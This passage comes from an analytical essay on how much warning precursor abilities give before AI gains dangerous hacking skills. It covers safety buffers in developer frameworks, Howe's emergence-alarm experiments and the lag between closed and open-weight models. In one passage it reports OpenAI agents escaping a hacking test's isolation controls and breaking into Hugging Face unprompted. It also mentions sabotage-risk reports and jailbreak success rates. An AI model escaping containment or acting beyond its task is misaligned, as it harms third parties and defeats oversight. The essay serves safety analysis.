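| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 0.4 months, or about 12 days |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | −1.8 months |

Between the first row and the second, the lag falls by 41% but the warning time falls by 94%, because noticing and responding still take nine months. With a gap of two doublings, no warning is left once ability doubles faster than every 4.5 months. The second row's twelve days of warning is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the lag, which for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from zero to 25 months.

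The delay in noticing an ability depends partly on how often people test for it. An ability that appears at a random time between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush the tests (Anthropic, 2026). That would raise the average delay from six weeks to three months and the longest possible delay to six months. With a six-month delay, the warning time in the table's second row would be −2.6 months.

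### Five premises

Anyone who relies on a precursor for warning is assuming five things:

1. AI masters the precursor task before it gains the dangerous ability.
2. The lag between them stays about the same.
3. Someone notices soon after AI masters the precursor task.
4. The lag is longer than noticing and responding take.
5. Someone who can respond does so.

The argument depends on all five assumptions. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be 59%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. The assumptions aren't really independent, since faster progress both makes the lag less stable and leaves less time to respond.

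The order is most reliable when the precursor is a step in the dangerous task. For example, an AI must find an unknown software flaw before it can exploit it. But attackers also use published flaws that their victims haven't fixed, and an AI could learn to exploit those without being able to find new ones. The order is even less reliable when two tasks only draw on similar skills. Most models were better at software than at hacking, but the reverse may have been true of Claude Mythos Preview.

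A stable lag is plausible because time horizons have grown at least exponentially in every domain where METR could measure them. If two horizons grow at the same rate, the number of doublings between them stays constant, but the lag in months shrinks as the doubling time falls, which it has in AISI's estimates. Outsiders also see progress in jumps, because they usually learn of a new ability only when a company releases a model. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index, and a jump of that size would eliminate all the warning time in the table's first row. If one new model can do both the precursor task and the dangerous one, the public learns of both abilities on the same day.

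Harmless abilities should be easy to notice, since companies advertise them and independent testers measure them. But the tests can fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. Astra might also have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws.

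People outside AI companies get even less warning, because the companies test models months before releasing them. OpenAI first warned about Astra's hacking ability less than four weeks before releasing the model. A government that watches only released models will therefore respond late.

Astra also provides a real response time to compare with the six months assumed above. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale. It isolated the model's test environments more strictly, paused work that didn't meet the new security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first public warning.

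Twenty-seven days understates the work involved, because OpenAI had been strengthening its hacking safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as "High", the level below Critical. The company could also gain time by slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. But slowing down doesn't help with other companies' models, and most responses outside the laboratory take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography by the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after they disclosed the weaknesses. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably need longer.

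Harm can also come before a model reaches the official danger level. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they got past the controls meant to isolate them, and notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. A forecaster who had calculated the warning time up to the Critical level would therefore have expected the danger too late. Safeguards planned for release wouldn't have helped either, because the break-in happened during testing.

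OpenAI's conduct that summer is the best evidence that anyone will act on a warning. Besides the delays, it accepted a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. But companies write their own rules and can change them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It has since clarified that it can still pause even where the policy doesn't require it, which is a weaker assurance than a commitment to do so.

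Competition is another reason a company might not act. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, but its response still depends partly on the least careful company.

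### How developers set a safety margin

Developers try to gain warning time by setting an alarm below the level of ability they consider dangerous. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit design. Google defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, and uses "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model is to each level. It sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to flag any model that might reach that level before Google's next full assessment.

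If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the threshold to keep what it calls its "safety buffer". It doesn't publish the size of this buffer, but time horizons show how large one would need to be. If ability doubles every D months and the alarm has to give m months' notice, then

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(m ÷ D).

Suppose the dangerous level in hacking were a horizon of eight hours. The table shows the horizon at which the alarm should go off.

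| What the alarm has to allow for | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months until the next test | 4 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| Six months until the next test and six to respond | 2 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 22 minutes |

Google's definition of an alert threshold matches the table's first row because it refers to the next assessment, not to the time a response takes. This may not matter for public releases, because Google can hold a model back until it judges the deployment safeguards adequate. But for misuse risks, Google requires those safeguards only before external release. Its separate rules on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, cover some high-risk internal uses.

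In April 2026 Google also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but less severe. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower levels but criticised the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The criticism is fair, because Google can change the size of the buffer and outsiders can't check it.

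OpenAI gets its margin by acting before it is certain. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model reaches one, experts investigate further. The company treats test results as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In Astra's case, this gained 25 days, from the announcement on 7 August to the confirmation on 1 September.

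With this rule, the size of the margin depends on the quality of the tests. Poor tests rule out very little, so the alarm goes off early and often. Better tests let the company wait until a model is closer to the threshold. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it uses its High level to prepare for Critical. For AI that can improve itself, it wants to have made significant progress by the High level on the security it will need at Critical. In hacking, its warning about Astra came about six months after its first High model.

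An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep a model clear of danger even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it couldn't make confident predictions over such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

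Since rewriting its policy in 2026, Anthropic has published roadmaps with safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its released models. It therefore has to argue in each report how far its models are from being dangerous. The change came as it was getting harder to test whether a model had crossed one threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. So that its case for safety would not depend on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. The policy is now at version 3.3, and the trust that helps oversee the company can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

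All three companies have traditionally run their main checks before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any large reinforcement learning run continues. Checking during training would shorten the delay in noticing and cover models that never leave the company.

### Early alarms and false ones

A lower alarm threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms. Howe (2026) measured this trade-off in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, using models small enough for one person to train hundreds of them.

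Howe trained 30 language models that differed only in their random starting points. Each one suddenly became able to continue a repeated sequence at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. This ability relies on a part of the network called an induction head, which builds on a simpler part that tracks the previous word. Howe set an alarm to go off when the simpler part became active. Howe also trained models that could never gain the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, so any alarm in these models was false.

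The alarm almost perfectly predicted the order in which the 30 models gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It went off a median of 975 steps in advance, or about 15% of the training run. However, even a nearly perfect forecast of the order can give almost no warning. An alarm based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the models equally well but went off only 50 steps in advance, when the jump was already under way.

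Howe studied how avoiding false alarms affects warning time in 466 other training runs, on arithmetic and handwritten digits. Howe allowed alarms to go off in at most 5% of the runs where the ability never arrived. On the digits, the best alarm within this limit combined several signals and gave 10,400 steps of warning, 60% of the wait for the ability. This alarm failed when the training method changed, because the signals that had prevented false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler alarm still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning after the change, but it was prone to false alarms where failed runs resembled successful ones. In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could meet the 5% limit.

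Some of the results did not transfer to new conditions. Thresholds tuned on arithmetic didn't work for digits, or the reverse. The 975-step lead didn't hold either, since halving the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, made the lead 2.27 times as long. What stayed roughly constant across 80 runs was a proportion. The alarm went off about 84% of the way to the ability, so

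time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

Howe then did five runs at a new learning rate, and a range based on this rule contained the result in all five. If large models behaved the same way, faster training would shorten the warning time in proportion, as faster doubling does in the lag formula.

Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In a new artificial language, the simpler part of the network was useful on its own, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could never gain the ability. Software skill could mislead forecasters in the same way, because companies improve it for paying customers and would do so even in a model they had deliberately kept bad at hacking. Howe's remedy was to require both the simpler part and early signs of the ability itself. For hacking, forecasters would wait for both high software scores and the first rise in hacking scores.

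The combined alarm gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the new language and no false alarms in 33 models that couldn't gain the ability. That is a good result, but 33 models are too few to prove that the false-alarm rate was within the cap, because a true rate of up to about 9% would be consistent with it. Even a 5% rate would be a nuisance if dangerous models are rare. If 5 of 100 new models are close to a dangerous ability and the alarm catches all of them, it will also go off for about 5 of the other 95, so about half of the alarms will be false. A company that has paused training for several false alarms may be slower to pause when the alarm goes off again.

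Howe's figures can't be applied directly to the largest models. They concern one harmless ability with a well-understood precursor, and most dangerous abilities have no known precursor inside the network. Companies also usually train a large model once, without also training versions that can't gain the ability, so they have little evidence about how often their alarms are false.

### From closed models to open ones

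A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls largely disappear when an open-weight model gains the same ability, because anyone can download and change the model. The time between these two events gives defenders a second period to prepare.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two recent estimates overlap, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind in general ability since January. The longer gap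 in hacking is a reason not to use a general index to predict when hacking ability will spread.

If the hacking estimates hold for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model should match it at hacking between January and April 2027. That forecast assumes the gap on tests also applies to attacks on well-protected systems, which are harder to measure.

Adding this interval to the earlier lag gives more warning for attackers who can't get the closed model to help them. With hacking ability doubling every 4.7 months, the warning time in the table was 12 days, and another six months raises it to about 6.4 months. The extra time depends on the closed model's safeguards and on nobody stealing its weights. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance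 of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses other protections, including automatic filters and account monitoring, so the real chance should be lower.

The most direct use of the interval is to find and repair software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company's models had already found critical flaws in major browsers and operating systems and written repairs for them. In August, OpenAI announced special access for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It later committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). OpenAI sells these tools, so it gains from making the deadline sound urgent, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI has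 also warned that defenders have less time to prepare.

After developers write a fix for a software flaw, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. OpenAI therefore also wants governments to make developers and users secure the systems they control, and to deal with older problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. A hospital with obsolete equipment may need much longer than six months to secure its systems, even if AI finds all their flaws in a week.

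Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress has made the debate about restricting closed models moot. He supports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that organisations should prepare for attackers with these abilities. He is right that restrictions can't keep the abilities from spreading for long. Restrictions can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay, since a flaw repaired in the fourth month can't be exploited by an attacker who gets an open-weight model in the sixth. The same few months would provide less protection in biology, because vaccines and laboratory controls take longer to put in place than a software update.
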